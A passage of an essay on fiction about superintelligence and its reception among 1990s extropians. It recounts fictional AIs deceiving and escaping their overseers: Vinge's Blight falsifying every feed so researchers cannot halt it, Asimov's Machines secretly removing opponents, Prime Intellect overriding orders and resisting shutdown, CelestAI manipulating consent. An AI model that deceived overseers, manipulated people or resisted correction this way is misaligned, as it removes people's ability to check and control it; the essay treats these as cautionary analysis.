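The archive contains instructions, which the novel calls recipes. The researchers follow some of them and build a local network faster than any at home. They add nodes, which further recipes modify. Within about a year, the network has become superintelligent, almost without their noticing, and their own trusted computers are now just a front end to it. No supply ship has come for six months. The researchers consider this a safety precaution, but they got the idea from the archive, and it has left them with only two ships.

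The new Power, later called the Blight, is three days old. The researchers can no longer check anything, because it falsifies every camera feed and every message from home. Only the copied minds of two researchers, hiding in the laboratory's network, understand what is happening. They fear the Blight, but they notice that it overlooks some things, and they work out a plan to deceive it.

Some of the humans have become suspicious too. Two of them confer in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching. Others put their children into cold sleep and load them onto a freighter, under the heading "Preparations for departure". The Blight knows about this and finds it amusing. Just before it is ready to spread, it finds an odd entry in an old inventory showing that somebody put a data container aboard the other ship, an armed frigate, a hundred hours earlier. It kills everyone still at the laboratory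 and goes after the frigate, whose crew have shut down most of their sensors so that nothing can get in. The Blight shines a laser on a single fault sensor that the ship cannot ignore, takes over the computers, and tries to stop the jump to faster-than-light speed. It is too late, and the frigate explodes. The freighter, which the Blight hardly notices, escapes with the children and the Countermeasure, the weapon that destroyed the Blight the last time.

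When Pham later hears a version of this, he asks how the researchers could have failed so badly. They had put their laboratory far from anyone else, they were apparently repeating an experiment others had tried, and they could stop whenever the results departed from the records. An alien trader explains that such recipes work only in the Transcend, so nobody can test them lower down, and that the machines they describe become conscious there. Ravna guesses from similar disasters that an early device probably leaked onto the laboratory's network and altered the information there. It could then have made the most cautious staff look incompetent and invented emergencies that called for more powerful devices with fewer safeguards.

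The researchers had planned to stop if they saw anything wrong, but the Blight controlled what they saw. This is the story's most convincing warning because it does not depend on the Zones or anything else peculiar to Vinge's galaxy. Any safety plan fails in the same way if the machine is the only source of information about itself for the people in charge.

Good had worried about which aims the builders would give their machine, but nobody at the laboratory chose the Blight's aims. The staff ran a hostile design by an unknown author, and it contained a trap. A team that wrote its own software would not face that danger. The trader mentions races that move to the Transcend to build their own utopias, and warns of "limitless possibilities for disaster" even if no existing Power interferes. The plot does not follow any of these races.

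The researchers were not wicked, although their government was in the earliest draft. Vinge recalled in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that Straum was then an empire that released the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. He dropped that version because the story was weak, not to make a point about technology. But the change made the novel more worrying, because the disaster now requires only some ambitious people who underestimate a risk.

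### What other Powers are like

Powers that prey on the Beyond are rare. Other Powers can be malevolent, playful or indifferent, but Ravna thinks nearly all of them have better things to do than "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". These Powers are closer than the Blight to what Vinge expected of real superintelligence in his essay. But he was writing an adventure story, which needs a villain, and a Power that ignored everyone could not have driven the plot.

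Scholars in the Beyond study the Powers in a discipline called Applied Theology, but they have little evidence. Few Powers keep talking to anyone for more than five or ten years before they lose interest, turn into something else or die. Ravna theorizes that intelligence and change go together, so beings that think this fast cannot stay the same for long. The change can also be so fast that it destroys whoever started it.

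To explain how the Powers might treat people, Ravna asks Pham to think of everything people do to animals, from the charitable to the genocidal, and to imagine a million versions of each. She also compares the galaxy to an ocean, with the Powers at the surface and everyone else far below. The Powers fish, and sometimes they poison the upper water, but they cannot easily reach the depths. Valuable things also drift down. Ravna works on a platform a thousand kilometres across, held up by antigravity fabric that comes from near the surface and that nobody at her level can make. Such goods are the main way ordinary people in the novel benefit from higher intelligence, and the traders who fetch them often die in the attempt.

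Vinge mostly kept the Powers offstage, but the opening was an exception. In a note in the manuscript, he complained that he really did not want to write from the Blight's point of view. The narrator considers several human emotions to describe the Blight, including elation and horror, then suggests that "simple hunger" might be more accurate.

An intelligence company that posts to the galaxy's news network argues that the Blight is unusually stable. It shows no sign of developing, so it may never lose interest in ruling the upper Beyond, and the company thinks that "in some ways it is less than a Power". On this view, the most dangerous superintelligence is one that has stopped growing, and people are normally safe only because Powers move on. Banks similarly had perfect AIs Sublime. The critic John Clute (2020), in his *Introduction* to the novel, notes that both authors have whole civilisations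 disappear upwards, and thinks Banks took the darker view. Vinge at least explained why Powers change, but not why the change should always take them away from people rather than towards something people need.

The helpful exception is Old One, nicknamed for staying in touch for eleven years. It wants to know about the Blight, so it assembles Pham from several bodies in a junkyard and the one mind it can revive there, and uses him as an agent. Brown compares him to "a human net terminal" through which Ravna can talk to the Power. While the Blight is killing Old One, the Power forces as much of itself as it can into Pham's head. This nearly kills Pham, but he later needs what remains there to operate the Countermeasure.

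Old One helps save a large part of the galaxy, but little suggests that it acted out of kindness. The Blight was murdering Powers, so Old One had its own reasons to fight. It also let Pham believe that his memories might be fake, and its remnant admits at the end that it could not have controlled him otherwise. Vinge compares its farewell to a human petting a loyal dog. Special Circumstances manipulated Gurgeh in a similar way, although he was able to go home afterward.

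### What the Countermeasure costs

The Countermeasure defeats the Blight by moving the Zones, after nobody in the novel has managed to reason with it or outwit it for long. The Countermeasure first pulls the boundaries inwards, which lets the Blight's fleet travel much faster for a few minutes, and takes so much energy from the local sun that the sky goes dark. The Slow Zone then expands thousands of light-years, into the Transcend, and the Blight dies because nothing like it can exist in the Slow Zone. Pham dies within minutes, and the Blight's fleet is stranded thirty light-years from its target, a journey of about a thousand years at the speeds now possible.

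The surge does the same thing to everyone else in its path, though they had no say in it. Societies in the Beyond depend on fast ships and clever machines, neither of which will work in the Slow Zone. Ravna sees the Countermeasure as "a savior that was going to kill a million civilizations", and thinks of the trillions who had been living in peace.

Finney disliked this ending and compared it to burning down a village to save it. He quoted one of Vinge's own characters: "In some ways the Revenge was a worse thing than the Blight itself." He estimated from distances given in the book that the affected region was about ten thousand light-years across. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, replied that the destruction "was rather part of the point", since anthills get squashed when men fight. He added that most of the galaxy was unharmed, and that the Blight might otherwise have consumed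 the entire upper Beyond. Sullivan is probably right that using the Countermeasure was the lesser evil, although the ants in his comparison are people.

The novel also hints at a kinder superintelligence. Carl Feynman told the list that he had once asked Vinge about the Zones, and Finney quoted his account. According to Feynman, Vinge had meant the Zones to be artificial, made by something as far above the Powers as the Powers are above us, but said that nothing in the book depended on the idea. Sullivan guessed that this being had made the Slow Zone and the Beyond as nurseries to protect young civilisations. Finney thought that would be overkill, since it condemns everyone in the Slow Zone to a limited standard of living. Even if Sullivan was right, this being protects people by keeping superintelligence away from them.

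### Why readers found it hopeful

Many readers still found the novel exhilarating. Brown read it in his late thirties and felt twelve again. Clute wrote of the "aspirational thrust" of a galaxy in which whole civilisations climb outwards and become something greater.

Pham's life follows that path. He is born in a castle, on a world that has forgotten spaceflight, and leaves on a starship at thirteen. Much later he wakes up in the Beyond, where ships travel faster than light. He has twice entered a world he could hardly have imagined, so he assumes he can do it again, and he calls the Transcend "Heaven". Readers who hoped to live through a Singularity could easily see themselves in him. Finney ended one message by promising that "Someday I'll have a galaxy of my own to experiment with". He was joking, but he was imagining himself as one of the Powers rather than one of the people beneath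 them.

Vinge gave readers good reason to think minds could become far greater than ours. Intelligence has no upper limit in the Transcend, and some early Singularity writers liked the idea enough to borrow the word "Power". He gave readers much less reason to think they would benefit. Pham loses his confidence after an evening with Ravna and the traders. He says that the little fish who swim up for a piece of godhood do not know "heaven from hell, even when they find it". When he finally sees the galaxy as a Power does, he has only moments to live.

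The people in the novel who live well live at a distance from the Powers. Ravna has a private beach, interesting work and friends of several species, until the Blight comes looking for information and destroys the place. She and the children she set out to rescue survive, so the ending is happy in a way. They end up on a planet whose inhabitants have only just learned to make cannons, deep inside the new Slow Zone, where no superintelligence can harm or help them.

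## What other stories pictured life after superintelligence?

People who discussed the Singularity also kept returning to six other works, written between 1950 and 2012. Machines take charge of human welfare in three of them but not in the other three. *Star Trek* remains the popular image of post-scarcity because its machines make food and goods on demand. But people still command its ships, and no superintelligence looks after them.

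### Asimov's Machines

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story set in 2052. Four supercomputers called Machines run the world's economy, one for each region, and war and famine are over. Nobody understands the Machines in detail. Mathematicians designed a robot brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process for ten steps. Asimov described machines helping to design better machines nine years before Good wrote about an "explosion".

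Like all Asimov's robots, the Machines follow the Three Laws of Robotics. First, a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

Lately the Machines seem to have made small mistakes. The world has too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing less than it should. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has someone ask one of the Machines about the steel, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then finds that the people responsible for the failures all have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and plans to ban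 the Society.

Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him he has it backwards. A Machine that knows an executive tends to disobey can allow for that in its next answer, so disobedience makes no difference. She thinks the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Since humanity would suffer badly without them, they are easing their opponents out of important posts while doing each as little harm as possible. One man loses his factory but gets a job as an engineer at the plant that replaced it.

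People in the story still have plenty to do. The official in charge of the North insists that the Machine is "only a tool" and that humans must still find new data and think of the right questions. His counterpart in Shanghai admits his job is mostly a sinecure. But people no longer have any choice about humanity's future. Calvin says the Machines may be leading humanity towards a farming society, or even a caste system, and would not tell people, because they would object.

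When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, Susan Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. He finds this horrible, and she suggests it may be wonderful. Deseret News (2026) noted in a retelling that Asimov leaves the reader to decide which of them is right.

Calvin's case is weaker than her confidence suggests. She admits that her theory is a guess, and the same events would fit Machines protecting themselves for their own sake. Because the Machines refuse to explain, Byerley cannot find out which is true. Her comparison with the climate also ignores that the Machines, unlike the weather, get people removed from their jobs for trying to control them.

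### Prime Intellect and the First Law

Asimov's Machines bend the First Law slightly. Roger Williams, an American programmer, wrote a novel in 1994 about a machine with almost unlimited power that takes the law literally. He put the novel online in 2002.

Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes a computer's takeover step by step. A researcher named Lawrence builds talking computers that must follow Asimov's Three Laws. A chip company offers him processors that exchange signals faster than light, and he uses ten million of them to build Prime Intellect. After a gunman attacks Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to let him appear live again, even when he orders it to. Lawrence is annoyed but pleased, because the First Law (protect humans) is overriding the Second (obey them), as he intended.

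Prime Intellect then discovers that the effect behind its chips also lets it move and alter matter. It finds Caroline Hubert in a nearby hospital, where she is 106, full of cancer and dying of a morphine overdose. It cannot let her die, so it keeps her heart beating, removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule, and then removes the tumours. She is still frail, and it can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time, so it decides it needs more computing power and turns some discarded silicon into a machine almost ten times as powerful as itself. Lawrence has already tried and failed to switch it off when two government men demand that he do so.

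Prime Intellect does all this to save one patient. Vinge expected built-in rules to make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, but here the rule to prevent harm gives the machine a reason to keep becoming more capable, since a stronger machine can always prevent more harm.

Soon afterwards Prime Intellect rebuilds the universe as a kind of simulation that keeps only what matters to humans. It also destroys distant alien life because it might threaten them. People become immortal and can have nearly anything they ask for. Six centuries later, Caroline's main occupation is a sport in which players die in elaborate, painful ways and Prime Intellect restores them. In his jacket copy, Williams lists what this "best possible future" has got rid of, including war, sickness and fear, and ends the list with "and nothing to do".

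Caroline eventually finds Lawrence, learns that he has no control over his creation, and works out how to force it to undo the change. The two wake up young on an Earth with no other people, where they have children, grow old and die. If they really have gone back, everybody else has been erased without being asked. But Williams suggested another reading in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, in which the pair are still inside the simulation. Prime Intellect would then have realized that it "cannot rely entirely on what people think they need".

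In the same essay, he blames Lawrence for letting the machine get out of control when he could have stopped it, and for giving it no ethics of its own, only rules framed in terms of people's immediate desires. Once the machine had godlike power, those rules also kept Lawrence from correcting it.

Williams also complained that people in the resulting world can no longer grow. He had known card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The first million was an adventure, but the second was "just a grind". He concluded that people enjoy a task because finishing it changes them. Blackjack is a simple game, though, and people who have exhausted it could take up something harder. The usual answer, that people could find fulfilment in greater intelligence, did not persuade him because he thought any mind that lives for ever will run out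 of room to grow unless it also forgets.

### CelestAI and the ponies

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, began as fan fiction about the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. In the story, according to the fan-edited fiction guide TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game, and the studio's chief executive, Hanna, is a leading expert on AI. She builds an AI to play Princess Celestia, the ruler of the ponies, and gives it a single drive to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

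CelestAI finds that it can do this best by uploading people, which means copying their minds to run on a computer. Every upload has a pony's body and lives in a version of the game's world. Hanna's design requires CelestAI to get people's consent before uploading them.

This protects them much less than it seems to. TV Tropes points out that CelestAI understands human psychology, thinks far faster than anyone, and can arrange events so that almost anybody would eventually agree. As more people leave, civilisation collapses around those who stay, which gives them another reason to go. CelestAI then harvests matter from other planets, including some with intelligent life.

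Life inside is good by most ordinary standards. CelestAI creates companions to suit each person, and these companions are full people, though they exist because somebody else needed them. The uploads can have friends, adventures, and work at whatever level they find satisfying, but not as human beings. CelestAI only cares about satisfying values through ponies, so even somebody who would be happiest without ponies has to have them.

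Hanna came much closer than Lawrence to a sensible goal. A machine built to satisfy people's values, without the last few words, might look after them very well. But once CelestAI is in charge, nobody can edit any part of the goal, including those words. Iceman later withdrew the story as a forecast of how AI would work, but it still clearly shows how a small mistake can become permanent.

### Egan's uploads

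The Australian novelist Greg Egan wrote about uploaded people who have no guardian. In *Permutation City* (1994), rich people in the mid-twenty-first century can keep living as software after their bodies die. They depend on computers that other people own, and those who cannot afford much computing time run slowly. A man named Paul Durham persuades some of the richest to pay for a simulated universe that, according to his theory, will continue to exist after the computer that started it stops.

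His theory turns out to be right, and they become immortal in a place with unlimited space and nobody with power over them. They must then decide what to do with eternity. One stowaway, Peer, has his mind edited so that he becomes passionately absorbed in one pursuit after another. He is perfectly content, but he escapes boredom only by making himself easier to please. The blog Educating Silicon, in a 2025 list of AI fiction, mentions the scene in which he carves table legs as one that stays with many readers.

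The inhabitants of Durham's universe set up a simulated planet, on which intelligent insect-like creatures evolve. These creatures work out a theory of their own world that doesn't require a creator, and the theory begins to override the rules that Durham's universe runs on. His universe falls apart without any attack by a hostile AI, and the survivors escape to a new one.

*Diaspora* (1997) takes place about a thousand years from now. Most people are software and live in self-governing communities called polises. Some were born there and have never had a body. Residents can change their own minds and senses, and they spend their time on mathematics, art and, later, exploration. People who have kept biological bodies live on Earth and have little contact with the polises.

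In March 1999, members of the extropians' list compared this future with the Culture. One liked *Diaspora* because it had no gulf between humans and AIs. Damien Sullivan replied that there was a gulf, but Egan put less emphasis on it. He said the AIs in the polises were immortal and much faster, and had many more senses. He also found many of the polises "dangerously solipsistic", whereas the Minds never pretend that reality does not exist.

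The gulf matters when two neutron stars collide and the radiation is about to strip away Earth's protection. Visitors from the polises warn the biological humans and offer to upload them. Many don't believe the warning or refuse the offer, and most of those people die. Egan's citizens respect a refusal, whereas Prime Intellect would have saved everyone with or without their agreement, and CelestAI would have found a way to get their consent.

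### Accelerando

The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) called Charles Stross's *Accelerando* "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre". The novel collects nine linked stories, first published between 2001 and 2004, about three generations of one family.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* starts cheerfully, with Manfred Macx, whom Fourmilab (2011) describes as a "venture altruist", travelling around early twenty-first-century Europe and giving away ideas that make other people rich. He believes that economics, which deals with scarce resources, is giving way to "agalmics", the allocation of abundant ones. In the opening story he helps some uploaded lobsters, who want to get away from humanity, find work in space.

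By the end of the century the abundance has arrived, but it does not belong to people. Machines have taken apart the inner planets to build solar-powered computers. The minds that live there trade through a system called Economics 2.0, which no ordinary human understands well enough to take part in. Marszalski observes in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that every school of economics has assumed that an economy exists mainly to meet the needs of biological human beings. Economics 2.0 does not exist for that purpose, although nobody designed it to hurt humans. It grew out of competition in which they could not keep up.

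Manfred's descendants end up in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. They call the minds nearer the Sun the Vile Offspring and argue about whether to leave the solar system before those minds decide to use Saturn too. Fourmilab says that even heavily augmented humans can see the new developments only dimly and from a distance. Stross thus keeps the greatest minds mostly offstage, which is one of the devices Vinge described to Blaschke.

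Stross makes one superintelligence part of the family. Aineko starts as Manfred's robot cat and becomes far cleverer than any of the humans. It often gets them out of trouble, but for its own purposes. It has worked out that humans are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. Stross has called the cat's body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster".

Readers can easily miss how badly things go, because the story follows a family that keeps escaping, and much of it is funny. Stross, posting on Hacker News as cstross, told people never to believe that the book was techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He wrote that "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories in something that is arguably not alive.

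### The stories compared

| Story | Source of the AI's goodwill | Who decides | Can humans grow into greater minds? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Minds take after the society that designed them | Mostly the Minds, though everyone has a vote | Apparently, but few try | Interventions abroad can kill billions |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | None that people can rely on | Powers at the top of the galaxy, ordinary people lower down | Yes, at great risk | Researchers wake the Blight, and the weapon against it ruins innocent civilisations |
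| "The Evitable Conflict" | The First Law, applied to all humanity | Four Machines, in secret | The story does not raise it | Opponents lose their posts, and humanity loses its say |
| *Permutation City* | No ruling AI | The uploaded people themselves | They can edit their minds freely, but may only become more contented | Their universe collapses |
| *Diaspora* | No ruling AI | The citizens of each polis | Yes, up to a point | A cosmic accident kills most of those who refuse to upload |
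| *Prime Intellect* | The Three Laws | Prime Intellect | Little sign of it | Life loses its meaning, and aliens die |
| *Accelerando* | None | Posthuman minds and their markets | Yes, but they stop being human | Humanity dies out |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | One programmed goal | CelestAI | Only if it suits their values, and only as ponies | Everybody becomes a pony, and other species die |

In the stories where a machine protects everyone, even the Culture novels, nobody can overrule it. Egan's characters control their own lives, and some die from decisions that a guardian would have prevented. None of these stories has a superintelligence that can keep everyone safe and that people can still remove from power.

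The column on goodwill is not much more encouraging. Asimov's engineers, Lawrence and Hanna all gave their machines a short, kind-sounding instruction and got results they had not foreseen. The Culture's Minds turned out much better, but Banks never told the story of the first ones. These are only stories, and an author who needs a plot will give the instruction a flaw, but the flaws in Lawrence's and Hanna's instructions are easy to understand and do not depend on a villain.

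Several of these books are known as utopias, though their writers did not intend them that way. Williams presented his paradise as meaningless, and Stross thinks of his novel as the story of an extinction. TV Tropes reports that some fans of *Friendship Is Optimal* had to be told that it was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. "The Evitable Conflict" is ambiguous because Asimov gave the last word to the character who approves of the Machines but never showed that she was right. Of the writers who put machines in charge of everyone's welfare, only Banks called the result his idea of heaven.

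Readers who find these worlds attractive have not necessarily misread them, because an author can intend a world as a warning and still make it better than ours in many ways. Caroline was dying in a hospital bed when Prime Intellect found her, and anyone in that position might reasonably choose to become a healthy, immortal pony. The large number of gloomy stories is also not good evidence about the real future. Educating Silicon notes that its own list has far more dystopias than utopias, and attributes much of the difference to utopia being boring to write about.

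## How did early Singularity writers use these stories?

The extropians argued about many of these books on their mailing list, and the archive still holds their messages from the late 1990s. Members borrowed words from the novels, used them to try to win converts, and compared possible futures with the ones in the books. They also picked up some assumptions from the novels without arguing for them, though this is harder to show because people rarely write down what they take for granted.

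### Page 47 of *True Names*

Kevin Kelly wrote in *Singular Visionary* that many internet veterans credited Vinge's *True Names* with shaping their ideas about how the internet should be run, especially on privacy and anonymity. Finney first came across the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, according to a message that Yudkowsky quoted in 1998.

Growing up, Yudkowsky had wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite science-fiction and fantasy worlds, and build his own planet. He then found the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) cited the second paragraph of page 47, where Vinge wrote that history would reach "a kind of singularity" and the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky first thought that Vinge was right, and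 then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

Vinge was making a forecast in that sentence, not telling a story. Yudkowsky came across the idea in a book of fiction, but no plot or character persuaded him of it. When he accepted it, he gave up his old daydreams, which had come from fiction.

A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". In his announcement to the list, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he described the essay as an attempt to convey the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

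These ideas do not fit together well, because if life after the Singularity is unknowable, nobody can know that it is worth hurrying towards. Yudkowsky had dealt with this problem by assuming that superintelligences would be ethical and would therefore look after him, but by 1998 he no longer took that for granted. He wrote then that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong, and that his new dream had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires".

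### Powers, the Mailman and the Transcend Point

Yudkowsky's original wording was "the Powers will be ethical", and he knew that the word "Powers" came from Vinge's fiction. In September 1998 he told Finney that Vinge's earlier stories were about people who increase their own intelligence, and that "Powers of pure AI" first appear in *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

By March 1999 the list was using the word "Powers" without explanation. One member debated whether "AI-based Powers" would kill people and "human Powers" would be their friends. Yudkowsky used the word to discuss a serious question about AI design that was unrelated to Vinge's fictional galaxy. He discussed whether "late-term Powers" might be "sensitive to the initial conditions", meaning that a superintelligence's eventual goals could depend on how it started out.

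Other borrowings are easy to miss. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) remarked that a superhuman mind might be very slow and added only "(Mailman)", trusting readers to remember the program in *True Names* that took a long time to answer. He named "Algernon's Law" after Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man much cleverer. The law states that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage.

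The most technical borrowing is the "Transcend Point". In Vinge's novel the Transcend is a region of space, but Yudkowsky used the word for a stage in the development of an AI that improves itself. He related three quantities:

- Power is the computing power the AI has.
- Efficiency determines how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power.
- Intelligence lets it improve its own code, which raises its efficiency.

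If each gain in intelligence raises efficiency just enough to produce another gain half as large, the gains soon become negligible and the AI levels off, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process keeps itself going, and the AI has reached the Transcend Point.

More had doubted that an AI of human ability would jump straight to being drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. He reasoned that humans all operate at about the same level, so there might be a bottleneck there that stops every kind of mind. But he thought, as "just a guess", that an AI was more likely to get stuck earlier, before it understood its own architecture, and then quickly pass the human level once it did.

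Yudkowsky's argument would work equally well with the name "takeoff point". But readers who know the novel will picture a sharp border with gods on the other side, and the relation between intelligence and efficiency might not produce such a border.

### The Culture as a "civilized Singularity"

In September 1997, some members asked for ideas on spreading the group's message. Damien Sullivan (1997) suggested in *LIT: Culture as civilized Singularity* that Banks might be better for this than Vinge.

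Sullivan found it "kind of odd" that Vinge had inspired so many early Singularity writers. *Marooned in Realtime* has a creepy mystery about the end of the human race, and in *A Fire Upon the Deep* people need "big fences" to protect them from the Powers. Vinge himself seemed to find the Singularity more inevitable than inspiring. Banks offered the same attractions, including AI, immortality and superhuman intelligence, but his humans survived without such fences.

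Sullivan traced the difference to what each author expected of the people who start the process. Vinge saw everything speeding up into a violent cataclysm. Banks noticed that those people are social and civilised, and assumed they would become more so. "One could even say the Culture is the result of a civilized Singularity", Sullivan wrote, and he considered something like the Culture about as likely as Vinge's version.

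The phrase still implies superhuman minds but little of the unpredictability, since Banks could describe the Culture's parties and manners. Vinge might have said that no Singularity has happened in a future that anyone can picture so clearly.

Sullivan wrote that the Culture, too, was "probably frightening to many", and listed its drug glands, sex changes, uploading and "living on the kindness of superhuman Minds". But he thought people needed only tolerance and wider horizons to accept it. Vinge's readers, by contrast, had to face the possibility of humanity being "convicted of inefficiency and wiped out".

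This advice about persuasion is sensible, but Sullivan didn't name anyone Banks had persuaded. Finney and Yudkowsky both came to the idea through Vinge, so a frightening author may still win people over, at least those who already like this kind of book.

The group returned to recruitment in February 1999, when Jane Kurtz proposed discussing transhumanism with science-fiction fans and asked which writers had portrayed transhumans. Another member suggested Bruce Sterling's *Holy Fire*, but David Blenkinsop replied that he had got bored and given up halfway. In *BOOKS: Dropping the Attanasio meme* (1999), a member complained that novels got onto the extropian reading list more for their ideas than their literary quality, and wondered whether this was because most extropians were scientists with "a stunted esthetic sensibility".

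### Shock levels

Yudkowsky's shock levels also became a recruiting tool. Exploring the galaxy, which is common in space adventures, is at level 2, and the Singularity is at level 4. Yudkowsky joked in 2000 that New Agers were at about minus 3, because pyramids could still impress them.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", which means shaping ideas so that they spread. In *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, it advised that careful wording could move people up the scale and that level 4 ideas could be made friendlier to newcomers. It also said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

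That warning was necessary because a numbered scale makes a higher level look like an achievement. Reading enough science fiction probably makes startling ideas easier to accept, but it does not make them more likely. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian wrote that he could comfortably talk about any scenario without believing it would happen. He added that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those already at them.

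### Was the Culture extropian?

The list debated the Culture's politics twice in 1997. On 1 April, Sullivan (1997) wrote in *LIT: Culture* that the Culture could easily be one of the civilisations in Vinge's Beyond. He doubted Banks's economics, but thought a society could "maybe" become so rich that people rarely traded and stopped using money.

Guru George answered the next day. He enjoyed Banks but thought he had "a good old Red bee buzzing around in his bonnet", and he found the Culture's AIs "just too damn bossy". He argued that no socialist society could have reached the Culture's level of technology, because progress depends on a kind of testing for usefulness that only capitalist societies allow. He thought something like the Culture could keep going once the technology existed, especially AI, and that its AIs might simulate market competition in the background and use the results.

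Sullivan replied that the Culture forbids almost nothing, and certainly not experiments. He said people would explore and invent to avoid boredom, and that the Minds have curiosity built in. This explains how the Culture could keep making progress, but George's main complaint was about how it had advanced that far.

Sullivan also considered what would happen if a citizen asked for a mole of widgets, or about 600 billion trillion of them. He supposed that the local Mind would refuse, but would provide a ship and factory equipment so the citizen could make them from unclaimed junk. He thought somebody might step in if the widgets were warships run by enslaved AIs. He added that perhaps nobody asks, because everyone in the Culture is supposed to be sane.

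The answer is ingenious, but it partly supports George. Without prices, something else has to determine which requests are reasonable, and in Sullivan's example the Mind does.

In September a member who signed as Paul Hughes raised the subject again. *The Culture-List (Ian M Banks)* (1997), sent under the name Bobby Whalen, describes his disappointment with a separate mailing list for Banks's fans. Hughes thought the Culture was "an amazing vision of the future" and had hoped to find people there who shared extropian values, but found "statists of all kinds". One of them had told him that the state was the lesser evil, and that he worried more about what Visa knew about him than what the government knew. Hughes asked the extropians whether the Culture was compatible with their views.

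Sullivan compared the Culture with the extropian principles. He thought it was clearly optimistic, keen on intelligent technology and willing to let people transform themselves. He thought it only "sort of" believed in boundless expansion, since its people consider it bad taste to break up planets. It was close to the extropian ideal of a society that organises itself without central control, except that it had no property, and he wrote that he didn't know how that worked.

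He did put Banks's argument about ships to the libertarians. He asked who would decide where a space habitat goes if it had no government and private owners controlled everything. Everybody on board has to go the same way, so the residents must make some decisions together, whatever they think of socialism.

Mark Grant thought the Culture abolishes property mainly by making the important things conscious, since nobody can own a ship that is a person. Anyone can own an object that is not conscious if they persuade somebody to make it, and they care less about keeping it because they can always get another. This doesn't work for things that can't be duplicated, such as the house with the best view. Grant noticed this problem and described *Excession* as a novel about what happens when people who can have anything suddenly find a unique object to fight over. He recommended Banks even to those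 who did not think the Culture was plausible.

### "Where do you want to live?"

On 17 March 1999 Yudkowsky asked the list, "Where do you want to live?" He suggested Permutation City, the Culture and the High Beyond, the part of Vinge's galaxy just below the Transcend, and let people name a world of their own. He called it "an entirely emotional question". Not everyone knew the books, so Anders Sandberg wrote a guide to them for a member who asked.

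Billy Brown chose the High Beyond in Vinge's galaxy because "there is actually something to DO". He did not want to spend eternity adjusting his own pleasures. In the High Beyond he could rescue civilisations from the Slow Zone or help keep the peace, and the Transcend would be nearby for later. Dan Hook also liked having real work, and added that people there do not depend on the superior beings and can grow without limit.

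Neither of them mentioned the Blight in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. They also relied on the novel's impossible physics, since its people have so much useful work partly because the Zones keep other civilisations backward.

Sandberg thought the Culture was fun but might become slightly bland, and that he was too cautious to live so close to the Transcend. He settled on the Logarchy in Walter Jon Williams's novel *Aristoi*, where a few hundred exceptionally gifted people govern after passing examinations open to anyone. The novel also came up in a separate argument among members about how stable a system of enlightened despots would be.

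James Fehlinger gave the longest answer. He rejected the Culture because the Minds have taken over civilisation and left the humans on the other side of "a vast gulf". He thought the Culture only pretends to decide things democratically, while the Minds hold absolute power. In his view, the Minds treat humans with a politeness "that barely covers their contempt", and human agents suffer agonies on the Culture's behalf in return for what it would consider trinkets. He expected the humans to die out slowly in comfort.

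The High Beyond did not suit him either, because an expedition into the Transcend might end up inside a Power. Permutation City was for billionaires. He preferred *Diaspora*, where uploading is free and almost everyone has done it. He cared about whether humans would all become superior beings together or be left behind by them.

Sullivan replied that the two futures were more alike than this suggested, and that Egan's world had a gulf of its own. In both, some people choose not to upload. In Egan's world, these people eventually die, while in the Culture their "godlike descendants" pamper them. Sullivan doubted that an ordinary human could even learn enough to contribute much after 9,000 years of progress by superhuman Minds. This did not disappoint him, since it was what he expected transhumanism to mean. He chose the Culture for "sheer fun and safety", and said that if he woke up there,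 he would upload and "start growing up in short order".

Fehlinger then explained that *Diaspora* appealed to him because Egan tells the story from the uploaded citizens' side, so they seem like the ordinary people and the biological humans seem exotic. Banks usually puts his readers among the humans, looking up at the Minds, so Fehlinger's preference came partly from where each novelist had placed the reader. He ended by admitting that he would not be too disappointed to wake up on one of the Culture's largest ships.

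Yudkowsky chose a future of his own called the Archive. Everyone could become godlike, but their earlier selves would keep running as separate people, including "the 'you' who first greeted the Final Dawn". He thought these earlier selves might find any number of meaningful things to do, and wrote that "life is good and there are gods to talk to".

Of these six, only Sullivan picked the Culture. The others mostly wanted useful work or a chance to become greater minds themselves, and did not think comfort was enough. In a different thread that month, another member wrote that he would rather have no Singularity than one that left him "at the mercy of posthuman Gods", and he expected every lover of freedom to agree.

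### Novels as labels for forecasts

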